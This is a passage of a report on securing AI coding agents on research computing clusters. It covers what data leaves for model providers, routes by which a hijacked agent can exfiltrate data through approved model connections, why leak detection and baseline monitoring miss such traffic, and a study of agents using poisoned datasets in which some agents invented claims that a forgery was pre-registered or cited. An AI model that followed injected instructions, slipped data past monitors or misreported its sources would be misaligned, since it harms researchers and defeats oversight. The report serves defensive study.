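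Most of these rules protect other users from the researcher's agent but do much less to protect her own projects from one another. NERSC's recommended mode would let the agent read project C, because it restricts only writing. Southern California blocks destructive commands against another group's directory, but this would not have stopped the hijacked agent, because she belongs to C's group and the agent only copied files. At Arizona, protecting C would depend on her noticing its path in a command she was approving. LUMI recommends containers, and NERSC advises them for running agents without prompts. A container would keep the agent out of C as long as she left C's directory out of it.

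## Confidential data and the connection to the model provider

A container can keep an agent working on project A out of project C, but if the model runs on an outside company's servers, project A's data still leaves the cluster. The product normally works by sending data to that company, and for some datasets even the first request breaks the rules for using them.

### What leaves the site

When a scientist uses Claude Code or Codex on the University of Southern California's clusters, the agent's program runs on the cluster and the model runs in the provider's cloud. At each step, the program sends what the model needs: the prompt, the contents of relevant files, code changes, command output and error messages. It does not upload the whole project, as USC CARC explains.

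The researcher writes only the prompt and may not realise that she is also sending other data to the model provider. Error messages are easy to overlook, but a program that fails on a malformed record often prints the record. A directory listing can reveal the name of a patient or an industrial partner. DOE tells teams to also count stored memory, retrieved documents, logs and details of the computing environment as data they send.

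The program usually resends the transcript with every request, so a table that the agent reads at step 3 of a 50-step session is included in each of the next 47 requests, unless the program shortens the transcript first.

How long the provider keeps this data depends on the account. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide for users of a Finnish cluster, lists retention periods of up to five years for Claude and 30 days for OpenAI. An institution's contract may set different terms and may still allow some retention. Berkeley Lab offers its staff commercial models through its CBorg service, under contracts with cloud companies. According to the lab's *Privacy and Terms of Use*, these contracts do not guarantee zero retention, and people at the provider may review data, for example to look for abuse.

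### Approval of the service and approval of the data

When a university approves a model service, its staff may use it, but sending it a particular dataset requires a separate decision, often by someone else, such as a funder, an ethics board or a company that supplied the data. For internal and confidential data, Clemson University requires both an approved service under contract and permission under the sponsor's, ethics board's and export-control rules.

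Approval also covers only one route to the model. Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* tells Harvard researchers to use cloud agents only with public data unless their school has a contract with the provider, although the model may be the same either way. Add-on tools can change the route too. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reminds users that a tool runs where its MCP server is, not where the model is. If another company runs that server, that company receives data that nobody approved sending to it.

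Data categories can be confusing even within one institution. Berkeley Lab's *About the CBorg AI Portal* permits "prudent-to-protect" data, but the terms of use exclude it.

For the researcher with three projects, a university contract with the provider is probably enough for project A, but it makes no difference to project C, whose members are not allowed to send its data anywhere.

### Disclosure to the provider and theft by an attacker

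If she uses the agent on C anyway, C's data goes to the provider. No attacker is involved, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would send the data. The provider may have promised not to misuse the data, and perhaps nobody there will look at it, but she has still broken C's rules.

Running the model on the site's own machines prevents disclosure to a provider but not theft, in which the data reaches somebody who wants it. In the hijacking described earlier, the attacker collected C's files from A's shared directory, so the files never had to cross the site's firewall.

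Disclosing data to the model provider can also make it easier to steal later, because the provider then holds a copy. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that attackers could take valuable data from industry partners without breaking into the nuclear weapons laboratories' infrastructure.

### The three-part rule

Under DOE's rule, a workflow is at risk of data theft if it can read restricted data, takes in content that the team does not control, and can communicate externally. Injected instructions can then make it leak the data. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the idea in 2025, called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The team should remove one of the three parts, or put an enforced control or a person between them.

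A team can apply this rule without estimating how often its model follows injected instructions. On a cluster, though, "externally" has to include any place that people outside the project can read, so A's shared directory counts as external for C.

Leaving C out of the container removes the restricted data without hindering a task that concerns only A. But if the researcher then wants to compare A's images with C's measurements, the agent needs C, so she has to remove something else.

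She could let the agent read only material she has checked. The agent would then lose web searches, new papers and most software documentation, making it much less useful for finding methods or explaining an odd result. She would also need to check A's own files, because the earlier attacker was a member of A. One practical option is to copy the pixel values and a few numeric fields into a new file and leave out all the free text. The agent could still make the comparison, but it would miss a colleague's note that the detector was faulty on Tuesday.

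Alternatively, she could remove the ways data could leave. The agent would use a model hosted inside the site, have no other network connection, and write only to a directory that only C's members can read. She would lose access to the strongest commercial models, live searches and automatic software installation. She would also have to submit requests for new measurements herself, because people outside C can read the instrument's queue and the agent could put a fair amount of C's data in a comment field.

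If she needs all three parts, she can put a control between them. *Trident* (2026) describes a design with separate models for planning, reading and setting policy. Only the reading model receives raw untrusted text. It has no tools, starts afresh on each call, and must answer in a format that the system fixed before the call. The planning model proposes tool calls without receiving the text, and ordinary code checks every model's output. If the planning model needs an image's exposure time, for example, the format allows only a number. A hostile note in the metadata could make that number wrong, but could not pass on an instruction to copy C's files.

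This design works well for questions with short answers. It is less useful when the agent has to follow a README or assess an argument in a paper, because a helpful answer would itself be free text. If the reading model runs at an outside company, the design also does not prevent disclosure to that company.

A person can do a similar job by carrying notes between two agents, one with web access and no restricted data, the other with the restricted data C and no way to send it outside. She would have to read each note before passing it on, which is feasible for a few notes a day but not for hundreds.

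### Why ordinary leak detection misses the model connection

As the earlier hijacking showed, data loss prevention tools can miss an agent's model traffic because it is encrypted and goes to an approved provider. The volume of traffic is also a poor warning sign, because an agent sends file contents all day in normal use. Li and colleagues therefore treat legitimate encrypted model traffic as the main route for taking data out through a hijacked agent.

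Decrypting the traffic would be of limited help. A passage from C's files looks like what an agent normally sends while working, so the filter would need information showing that this task did not need C. A hijacked agent can also re-encode the data or describe it in words, so that a search for known patterns misses it. Comparing the agent's behaviour with its task requires monitoring on the cluster itself.

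An attacker can steal confidential data through the approved connection to the model provider. One way is to make the agent run a command that sends the data to the same provider using a key from the attacker's own account. The firewall records a connection to an approved address, and the attacker can open the data from that account. Some providers also fetch web pages on their own servers. If the model requests a page from the attacker's site and puts the data in the page's address, the provider's server sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the page. The research site's network records show only the usual model connection.

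### Four ways to limit the connection

| Option | What the provider still receives | Main benefit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named destinations only | Everything the agent reads | Blocks connections to unknown sites | Data can go to any permitted site |
| Gateway in front of the model | Whatever the gateway forwards | One place to manage keys, log requests and refuse some data | Anyone who breaks into the gateway can read the prompts |
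| Model hosted by the computing centre | Nothing | No disclosure to a model company | A hijacked agent can use other ways out |
| No outbound network | Nothing | Closes every network route to the outside | Shared directories, and exports by people |

DOE calls blocking unexpected outbound connections one of the most effective controls against data theft. It is a good first step, but the list of permitted destinations has to be short. Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that an agent can send data to any domain on the list. The guide's standard proxy checks only the host name that the program supplies, so code inside the sandbox may be able to reach a different host by supplying a permitted name. Docker, which makes container software, adds that allowing a domain as broad as github.com also allows access to anything its users post there, and that an agent could use such a site to send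 data out.

The limits may also cover less than a user expects. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies them to shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's web-fetching tool and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. A team that wants one boundary around everything therefore has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

That container still has to connect to the model, so *Security Policy*, the documentation for an agent sandbox designed for clusters, accepts an open network as a trade-off. Anthropic's guide describes a stricter arrangement, in which the container has no network of its own and can communicate only with a proxy outside it.

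If the proxy handles model requests in readable form, it can act as a gateway. It adds the site's key to each request, so the agent never holds the key, and it can log or refuse requests. It can also block requests that carry an attacker's key, provided the agent has no other route to the provider. Confidential data in ordinary requests still reaches the provider unless the gateway withholds it.

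LLNL runs a gateway to commercial models and also hosts open-weight models in its separate security zones, so that data can stay in its own zone. The hosted service allows 20 requests a minute by default, which is enough for one agent taking a step every three seconds but not for ten agents in parallel. *The Brookhaven AI Inference (BRAIN) Platform* (Lin, 2026) gives rising commercial prices as well as data security as reasons for a similar service at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

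A model hosted on campus can still be outside the environment where the institution keeps sensitive data. The University of Utah hosts an open model, Qwen3.6, which its cluster users can connect to through an agent program. As of May 2026, the university's CHPC told users in *Coding Agents* not to use that program in the Protected Environment, where the university keeps sensitive data, because the model's server was outside it. Staff were also still checking whether the program sent any data in the background.

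Researchers may not lose much quality by using a local model. Utah's staff consider Qwen3.6 competitive for most coding work, though less reliable on large workflows. National laboratories have fewer models to choose from, because Energy Department guidance bars DeepSeek's models, including the open-weight ones, from the department's systems. A small local model may also be much easier to hijack, as the earlier tests found, so programmes also need to close the other routes by which it could send data out.

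Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, bans outside model services from its cluster, even for test data, unless a project has a formal exception. It allows offline models with outbound connections disabled. Researchers can also have an outside model write a workflow script elsewhere, then review the script and run it on the cluster themselves. That gives them much of the help with coding, but not an agent that can read an error from a run on the real data and fix it.

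Closing the network does not stop people from exporting data. UK Biobank (2026) reported three cases in which participant-level data exported from its research platform was listed on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. In one case, someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. An agent running under a researcher's account could have that researcher's export rights.

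### Current rules for restricted research data

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that US laws, regulations or government-wide policies require people to protect. Emory University's *CUI Federal Regulations* gives NIST SP 800-171 as the default security framework for CUI outside federal systems, for example at universities. Defence contracts also require outside cloud services that store, process or transmit covered information to meet a standard equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security baseline. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, argues that a model processes every prompt, so this requirement applies as soon as CUI can reach a prompt. The company benefits from strict readings, but the requirement's wording makes this one hard to avoid.

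An agent can therefore work with CUI only if the cluster, the model service and every tool that receives the data meet the applicable requirements. LLNL's gateway accepts CUI but not personal or classified information. Berkeley Lab, also an Energy Department laboratory, does not allow CUI on its gateway.

The US government restricts the transfer of export-controlled technology, software and data to other countries or their citizens. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so it matters where a provider processes prompts and who at the provider can read them. NERSC does not allow export-controlled code or data on its systems, although the same policy also mentions prior written approval for such material. A researcher without that approval can't switch to a local model there instead, because the data should not be on the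 system at all. Purdue RCAC tells users to confirm that regulated or export-controlled data is on an approved system before an agent accesses it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved researchers access to human genomic data on condition that they do not share it with anyone not covered by their access request without written permission. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that entering this data into a public AI tool breaks the agreement. A service under a university contract is less obviously "public", but its provider is still an outside party, so a researcher should presumably get NIH's approval first. An agent avoids this problem if its model runs inside the approved environment. In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data, which Harvard Medical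 School still listed as under consideration in November 2026.

UK LLC, which provides a secure environment for data from British population studies, is stricter. In December 2025, researchers could still ask for permission to bring in a model. Under the policy of May 2026, they may not bring in any pre-trained model or model weights, or take any model out, though they can apply to use other AI methods inside. In practice, the ban on pre-trained models rules out even a language-model agent that runs without a network connection, because a research group could hardly train a useful one from scratch there.

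OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English patient records, does not let researchers work directly with the data. According to OpenSAFELY, they write code elsewhere, the platform runs it, and people check the results before releasing them. The platform does not permit language models as an analysis method. In principle, an agent could still use synthetic records to help write ordinary statistical code, but it couldn't examine the real records to find out why a result looked odd.

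### When an output is restricted too

DOE warns that code, analyses and summaries generated from controlled inputs may need the same handling as those inputs. An average over thousands of C's records might be safe to share, but a table with one person per row is not. For cases in between, a useful test is whether someone could recover restricted data from the output.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share a trained model that produces only summaries, but sharing one that can reproduce participant-level data, or generate an equivalent, counts as giving direct access to the data. NIH is stricter and treats any generative model developed from its controlled-access genomic data as derived data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH is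 concerned that models can memorise and leak their training data.

Testing for recoverability is not enough for export-controlled work, because the method a document describes may itself be restricted. DOE therefore says that outputs describing export-controlled or dual-use methods may need review, whether or not the agent read a controlled file.

After an agent reads C's data, pieces of it may also remain in easily overlooked places such as the agent's transcript, memory notes, temporary files and error logs. The safest default is to put everything from such a session in a directory that only C's members can read, and have someone who knows C's terms release individual results. This takes staff time and delays sharing, but without it a member of A could find C's data in an old error log.

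## False datasets and compromised tools

An agent can stay within every limit on what it reads, changes and sends, and still give its researcher a false answer if it downloads a false dataset. Suppose the researcher lets her agent download public data, and it needs a star catalogue to calibrate project A's images. Someone has uploaded a copy of the catalogue with a few hundred values changed. The agent finds this copy, fits the model and writes the result to A's directory.

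This is data poisoning, which means altering data so that an honest analysis of it reaches a false conclusion. The agent does exactly what she asked, so the file system and the scheduler have no forbidden action to block. Unlike a prompt injection, the altered catalogue contains no instruction, so a model that ignored every injected instruction would still fit the wrong values. The harm is the false result, which may end up in a paper before anyone doubts it.

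The distinction between prompt injection and false data can be unclear in the README file that comes with a dataset. An instruction to delete the genuine catalogue is prompt injection, but a false claim that the genuine catalogue has a calibration fault is not, and the agent has to judge it as it would a claim in a paper. Training a model to ignore instructions in files probably does little to protect it from false claims.

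### Altered copies of public datasets

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) provides the best evidence on how agents handle poisoned data. In its threat model, an attacker downloads a public dataset, alters it to support a chosen conclusion, and uploads the altered copy to an open repository. The attacker has no access to the agent, the scientist or her prompts. The scientist is honest, and nobody has tampered with the model. If her agent finds and uses the copy, she publishes the attacker's conclusion as her own independent finding.

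Companies have long paid for this kind of result. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product", but producing doubt then took ghostwriters, willing academics and a lot of money.

The researchers altered datasets on five topics, making two versions of each. One version contradicts what the original supports, and the other exaggerates it or invents a trend in the opposite direction.

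| Topic | What the original data supports | What the altered versions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks has barely changed | The gap has grown, or shrunk, since 2021 |
| Fertility in Europe | Immigration and fertility are not strongly related | Immigration strongly lowers, or raises, fertility |
| Generative AI and motivation | People are less motivated once the tool is taken away | They are more motivated, or much less |
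| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The rate for Black drivers has barely changed | The rate has fallen, or risen, since 2018 |
| Self-driving cars | By simple accident counts, they are safer than human drivers | They have more, or fewer, serious accidents |

Several of the copies included data missing from the genuine datasets. The original hiring data stopped in 2021 and the police data in mid-2018, so the researchers added invented later records. They also invented mileage figures for the car data, which are needed for a fair comparison but missing from the real data. An agent looking for recent or complete data would therefore have had good reason to prefer the false copy. Every copy also came with a README written to support the false conclusion.

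The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. One researcher altered the data, and another wrote the prompts separately without mentioning any dataset. Each topic had a one-sentence prompt, a more detailed one, and a long one that asked for critical analysis. Five repetitions of every combination gave 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. Its false findings reached the final report without a caveat in 49.56% of all runs, and with a caveat or some doubt about the data in another 9.78%. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs (27). They blamed a methodological or reporting error in 23 of these and suspected deliberate manipulation in the other four.

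Gemini reported the false findings without a caveat in 62.0% of its runs, Claude in 55.33% and Codex in 31.33%. Codex flagged problems most often, but in only 11.33% of its runs, compared with 4.67% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. The two versions of each dataset misled the models about equally often, so an attacker could apparently choose either conclusion.

Asking for critical analysis reduced the share of runs that ended in a false conclusion, from 61.33% with the one-sentence prompt to 26.67% with the critical prompt. Greater suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, because the share of runs in which the agent flagged a problem showed no reliable trend. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents never downloading the dataset. But downloads fell by only 14 percentage points, while false conclusions fell by 35, so most of the improvement must have come after the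 download, often because the agent decided that the data did not suit the method it had been asked to use. Agents might have accepted a forged dataset that suited the method better.

Some agents also made the forgeries look more credible. One wrote that an altered dataset was pre-registered, a claim that appeared nowhere in the dataset's files. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited the altered copy, when the paper cited the original. Some agents found both versions but still repeated the README's criticisms of the original, so having both did not always correct the error.

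### A critical persona and a provenance audit

The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs. The first was a system prompt that described a rigorous, sceptical scientist. The second added an audit of each dataset's provenance (where it came from and who vouches for it). The agent had to look for credible papers that use the dataset, check its downloads and other signs of popularity, run simple statistics on it, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it.

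| Condition (150 runs each) | Agent used the altered data | False data reached the results, with or without a caveat | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

With the persona alone, 16.67% of runs reported the false findings without a caveat, compared with none with the audit. The persona mostly led agents to add caveats to findings they still reported. This is an improvement, but a caveat can easily be lost when someone else quotes the finding.

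Agents still used the altered data in 40% of the audited runs, even though the measured attack success rate was zero. This is because the scoring counts an attack as failed if the agent fully identified the manipulation, even if it also analysed the data. With no successful attacks in 150 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The audit raised few false alarms. It advised against a genuine dataset in three cases (2.0%), each time because of real oddities in the data.

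Comparison with related datasets was the check most closely associated with a high-risk verdict, followed by the simple statistics. This doesn't show which check works best alone, because the agents based their verdicts on the same five scores and the researchers did not test the checks separately.

Counting a dataset as suspect if any of the three agents flagged it raised detection under the audit by a further 18.67 percentage points, because one agent sometimes caught what another had missed. DOE warns that agreement between two models does not prove a result correct, since they can share errors. A second agent is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a result than for confirming it, and each extra agent will also raise some false alarms.

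The percentages probably don't apply to a laboratory today. Newer models have replaced all three, and the newer ones may be better at spotting forgeries. The repositories were also partly simulated: to avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept their copies private and gave the agents a search tool that made them look public, with instructions to try it before searching the wider web. A new upload might be harder to find on the open internet, although an attacker could try to raise its search ranking. All the data was in tables and concerned contested social questions. In physics or chemistry, a model may have stronger priors about the right answer, but a forgery may also take more expertise to recognise.

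A more serious limitation is that nobody tried to beat the audit. It caught flaws such as impossible values and suspiciously even distributions, which a careful forger would remove. Popularity is easy to fake because three of the four platforms count the owner's own downloads. Defeating the comparison with other datasets would be harder and might require several forgeries that agree with one another, but an attacker with an AI model could produce those too.

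The attack depends on the agent accepting somebody else's copy of a dataset, so fetching it from the original publisher avoids much of the problem. A checksum (a short value computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does) will reveal any difference from the publisher's version, without anyone having to judge whether the numbers look right. Neither measure helps when the original is false, or with the invented police records for 2019 to 2024, which have no genuine version to compare them with. For such data, the team needs scientific checks. DOE recommends comparing results with a trusted reference case and checking units, ranges and conservation laws. Conservation laws may expose a forged table of particle energies, but they don't apply to hiring statistics.

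### Software that runs with the agent's permissions

A compromised tool is dangerous in a different way from a false dataset, because it can take actions. DOE tells teams to treat MCP servers, agent skills, plug-ins and downloaded model weights as "software that runs with your permissions". The same applies to ordinary packages, the code libraries a program builds on.

In 2026, attackers compromised several packages that agents or scientists use. In March, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which Datadog Security Labs describes as a widely used proxy layer for model providers. A laboratory might use it to build a gateway that keeps its keys away from its agents. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes most Python packages, states in its incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026)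 that the attackers had obtained a publishing token through a compromised dependency, Trivy. Trivy is a security scanner that DOE lists among the tools for finding vulnerable packages.

Someone reported the malware after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took about as long again to quarantine it. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a lower count of 46,996, but for a window of only 46 minutes.

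The second case hit research more directly, and may have been aimed at it. On 8 June, attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of six packages for genomics, the analysis of patients' traits and graph machine learning (Raj, *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, 2026). The Python advisory database also attributes one of the malicious releases to stolen credentials (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-234*, 2026). The malware was in a compiled part of the package, so a scientist would not have found it by reading the Python source. When a program imported the package, the malware ran, looked for keys, including those for AI coding tools, and tried to copy itself to other machines the user could log in to. Raj warns that where a group shares login keys, one infected laptop could spread the malware to a whole cluster. Requiring a second factor at login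 should make this harder.

The malware also changed coding agents' settings files in any repository the victim could edit. Fogel (2026) explains that opening such a repository in one of several coding tools, including Claude Code, then ran the malware even if the user installed no package. A team that vets packages but lets its agent open any repository is therefore still highly exposed to this kind of attack.

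Such attacks continued on 17 November, when someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an agent-building package with about 41,000 downloads a week. Read (2026) found in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. Both versions were gone within an hour, and the cause was still unconfirmed when Read wrote.

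A sandbox protects much better against this kind of malware than against poisoned data. In a container that holds only A's files, has no keys and gives commands no network access, the malware would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. But if the researcher builds the container on her own laptop, the packages may run there first, where all her keys are stored. She should build it on a machine or in an account that holds no keys.

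### Skills and model weights

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as submitting jobs to a certain cluster. Public registries offer large numbers of them. A malicious skill can contain ordinary malware, but it can also contain plain-English instructions that manipulate the agent, for instance by telling it to suppress a security warning. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss these instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that manipulation of the agent's behaviour was the second most common pattern in 157 confirmed malicious skills.

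Estimates of how common such skills are vary widely. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the 157 came from 98,380 registry entries, or about 0.16%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 in a single registry, ClawHub, making up roughly 20% of its contents. Both figures could be right for when and where they were measured, since *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces most of the malicious skills it collected from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of any particular download.

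Registries' own checks are not enough. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to have security checks. Separate scanners vary widely. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, one caught 84.0% of malicious skills, but more than 40% of its warnings were about harmless ones. Another caught only 8.7%. Many skills are short enough for a person to read in full, which is rarely true of a package. A research group that needs only a few skills could also write its own.

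Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Some older file formats for weights can also store Python commands that run when a program loads the file. DOE recommends formats that cannot do this, such as safetensors, which stores the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. These formats make the file safe to load, but the model may still perform poorly, or someone may have trained it to give wrong answers on certain inputs.

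### Checks before installation

Most of the available checks are cheap, but each of them covers only part of the problem.

| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The team gets the release it chose, not the latest one | Malware in that release, or in a file added to it later |
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one the team recorded | Anything already wrong with that file |
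| Signature or attestation | Which key or build process published the file | A release made with a stolen identity |
| Waiting period | Others have had time to find a problem | Malware that nobody notices in time |
| Code-free weight format | Loading the weights runs no hidden commands | A model trained to behave badly |
| Approved list | A named person has accepted this version | Whatever that person overlooked |

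Version pinning would have protected many LiteLLM users. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations fetched the latest version. Pinning LiteLLM is not enough if another package installs it as a dependency. Willison reports that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM and 88% of them did not pin it in a way that would have avoided the malicious release. A lock file solves this by listing the exact version and checksum of every package, including indirect dependencies. PyPI notes that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so its output is not a lock file. The checksums matter because a publisher can add files to an existing release. Since July, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*.

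Signatures would have been less reliable. An attestation is a signed statement of how a release was built, and a missing one can show that somebody bypassed the project's usual process. But the malware in the June attack could use a victim's build system to produce genuine-looking attestations for malicious packages. Such an attestation correctly identifies the system that signed the package, but it is not evidence that the package is safe.

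A waiting period perhaps gives a research group the most protection for the effort. PyPI suggests refusing any package published in the last three days. It removed the malicious LiteLLM release in about two and a half hours and the six bioinformatics packages in about half an hour, so a three-day wait would have avoided both, as well as the Microsoft case. Few analyses need a package that new, but teams need a way to let security fixes through sooner.

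DOE tells each project to keep an approved list of its tools, servers, skills and models, and to review each item again before updating it. This is harder for an MCP server that another organisation runs, because the operator can change it without giving the team a new version to review. A local copy at a fixed version is safer where one exists. The agent also has to be restricted to the approved list. If it can install anything, it may choose a package because the name looks plausible, and SC Media reports that the June attackers also published fakes with names such as "langchain-core-mcp".

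### What agents change

Scientists have always dealt with bad data and bad software packages, so it is fair to ask whether AI agents change the problem or only make more people worry about it.

The speed of agents changes the risk less than one might expect, because an automated build that fetches the latest version can also install a malicious package within minutes of its release. The LiteLLM figures suggest that a large number of systems already worked this way. Agents increase the number of installations, but the existing remedies for software apply to them almost unchanged.

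Scale is a greater concern with false data, because one altered upload can reach every laboratory whose agent searches the same repository, and the attacker doesn't have to recruit anyone. Several groups might then publish the same false result and appear to confirm one another. Gyevnár and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which each published finding makes the dataset look more credible to the next agent. This is plausible, but they say the attack has not yet been observed, and their experiment ended with the agents' reports, before any scientist had read them.

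The biggest change is probably that a person no longer reads the README, though the evidence for this is indirect. The study had no human comparison group, and a graduate student might also have believed a well-documented dataset that had exactly the missing years. Still, someone who works in a field often knows who collects its data, and may find it odd that an unknown account has six more years of police records than the researchers who built the original dataset. She can also email those researchers. An agent could do most of this checking, but in the audit it rarely did so unprompted, although it did much better when told to.

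Feng and Liu warn that researchers who delegate their work to agents cannot adopt the "accept all" habit of casual AI-assisted programming, because a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field. But reading every file would use up most of the time that agents save. Agents choose datasets much less often than they run commands, so the choice of dataset is a sensible point at which to ask the researcher to decide. In the calibration example, the agent could run the audit and then propose the catalogue, showing the researcher who published it, whether its checksum matches the original, and where it disagrees with other catalogues. She would then make one decision about something she understands, before the altered values enter the analysis.

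## Watching agents at run time and stopping them

Most of the controls described so far are set before an agent starts. A site also needs controls that work while the agent is running, because a limit may have been set wrongly, and some harmful actions stay within every limit.

A site can prevent an action, detect it, or contain its effects. In the three-project example, the file system prevents the theft if it refuses to open project C's files. A monitor detects the theft if it records that the agent opened them and raises an alert. The scheduler contains the theft if it suspends the agent's job before the agent has copied everything. Prevention is best where possible, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. But file permissions can't distinguish a useful request to the model provider from one that also contains stolen records.

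### Monitoring designed for people

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured agent use on a Harvard cluster for 26 days in July and August. People running coding agents made up 19.5% of users but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, 20.8 times the human rate, and kept working through nights and weekends. They cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Some of the difference may come from the kind of researcher who uses agents.

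A burst of commands at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may now mean only that the account's owner left an agent running, whereas it used to be a fair sign of a stolen password. An administrator who gets this alert every night will probably raise the threshold, and a hijacked agent that copies files at an ordinary agent's pace will then go unnoticed. Destructive commands are also poor warning signs, since agents on the Harvard cluster issued 5,612 commands to kill processes, while people issued 24.

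Agents and people share accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer which commands came from agents by tracing each process back to a known agent program or to a person's terminal.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other national agencies, warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. It recommends, among other measures, using rules or behavioural baselines to trigger alerts or pauses. A baseline describes what an account or agent usually does, whereas a behaviour profile states what an agent may do for one task. As noted earlier, a baseline may miss the hijacked agent opening C's files. Under a profile for a task on A, opening the first of those files is a violation.

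Li and colleagues divide a profile into five parts. For the three-project agent, it might contain the following limits, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Limits for the task on project A |
|---|---|
| Data access | Read A's images, up to 200 GB; write to one new results directory |
| Network | Connect only to the model provider; send up to 50 MB an hour |
| Tools | Python, a plotting program and the job submission tool |
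| Execution | Run for up to 72 hours with 64 GB of memory |
| Data flow | Use nothing from B or C; exchange no files with other agents |

Some of these limits could also go into a sandbox, which is better because it blocks the action instead of reporting it. A profile is most useful for limits that a container doesn't normally enforce, such as those on how much data the agent sends to a permitted destination or on file transfers between agents.

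The researcher can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from her task description. Li and colleagues advise having a person review the result where security matters most. They consider the profile the main limitation of their approach, because an action does not count as a violation if an overly broad profile allows it.

### How AEGIS works

AEGIS, the monitoring system that Li and colleagues built, checks an agent against its profile in five steps.

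1. Before the agent starts, AEGIS turns the profile into rules, signs them, and ties them to the agent's Slurm job number. This prevents an attacker from substituting a looser profile.
2. A monitoring program on each compute node records six kinds of system call, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to another machine, sending data, and starting a program. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel.
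3. Every second, the monitoring program sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The evidence lists the files the agent accessed and how much data it moved. The verifier also issues random challenges to prevent delayed reports.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time.
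5. AEGIS responds through Slurm. For a minor violation, it gives the agent less processor time and memory. For a moderate one, it removes the agent's access to shared files. It suspends the job for a severe violation, and for a critical one it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

This design assumes the agent itself runs as a Slurm job. Agents often run on login nodes, so a site would have to move them or extend the monitoring. Each job the agent submits has a new number and would presumably need a profile too.

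### What the tests show

Li and colleagues staged one attack for each of the four routes described earlier, all on a single compute node, and ran each attack three times. AEGIS detected all 12 in the first report after the attack began, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay was this long because the test started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every tenth of a second, the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, and with reports every ten seconds it rose to five seconds.

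The verifier used only about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. But recording the system calls slowed file opening by 24.0% and file reading by 28.3% in a worst-case test of programs that did nothing else. Most scientific jobs would slow down much less. Agents may come closer to the worst case than people do, since on the Harvard cluster they used file-reading and editing tools 28 times as often per submitted job.

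The detection results are weaker evidence, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the profiles. In separate controlled tests, switching off any one of four detection mechanisms made AEGIS miss only the attack that matched that mechanism. One of these mechanisms searches for known injection phrases and is off by default. Without it, AEGIS detected three of the four attacks, still more than any of the simpler defences described earlier. These tests show that AEGIS works as designed, but not how well it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

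AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows. Even if these actions were a random sample of real work, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. At the median pace on the Harvard cluster, an agent issues about 210 commands an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms an hour for each agent. If each alarm suspended a job, researchers would soon want the system switched off.

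### What can leave in half a second

Between 50 and 519 bytes left the node before AEGIS detected each attack. These amounts are tiny mainly because the test payloads were tiny. The most an attacker could take is the transfer rate multiplied by the delay:

| Transfer rate | In half a second | In a full second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 6.25 MB | 12.5 MB |
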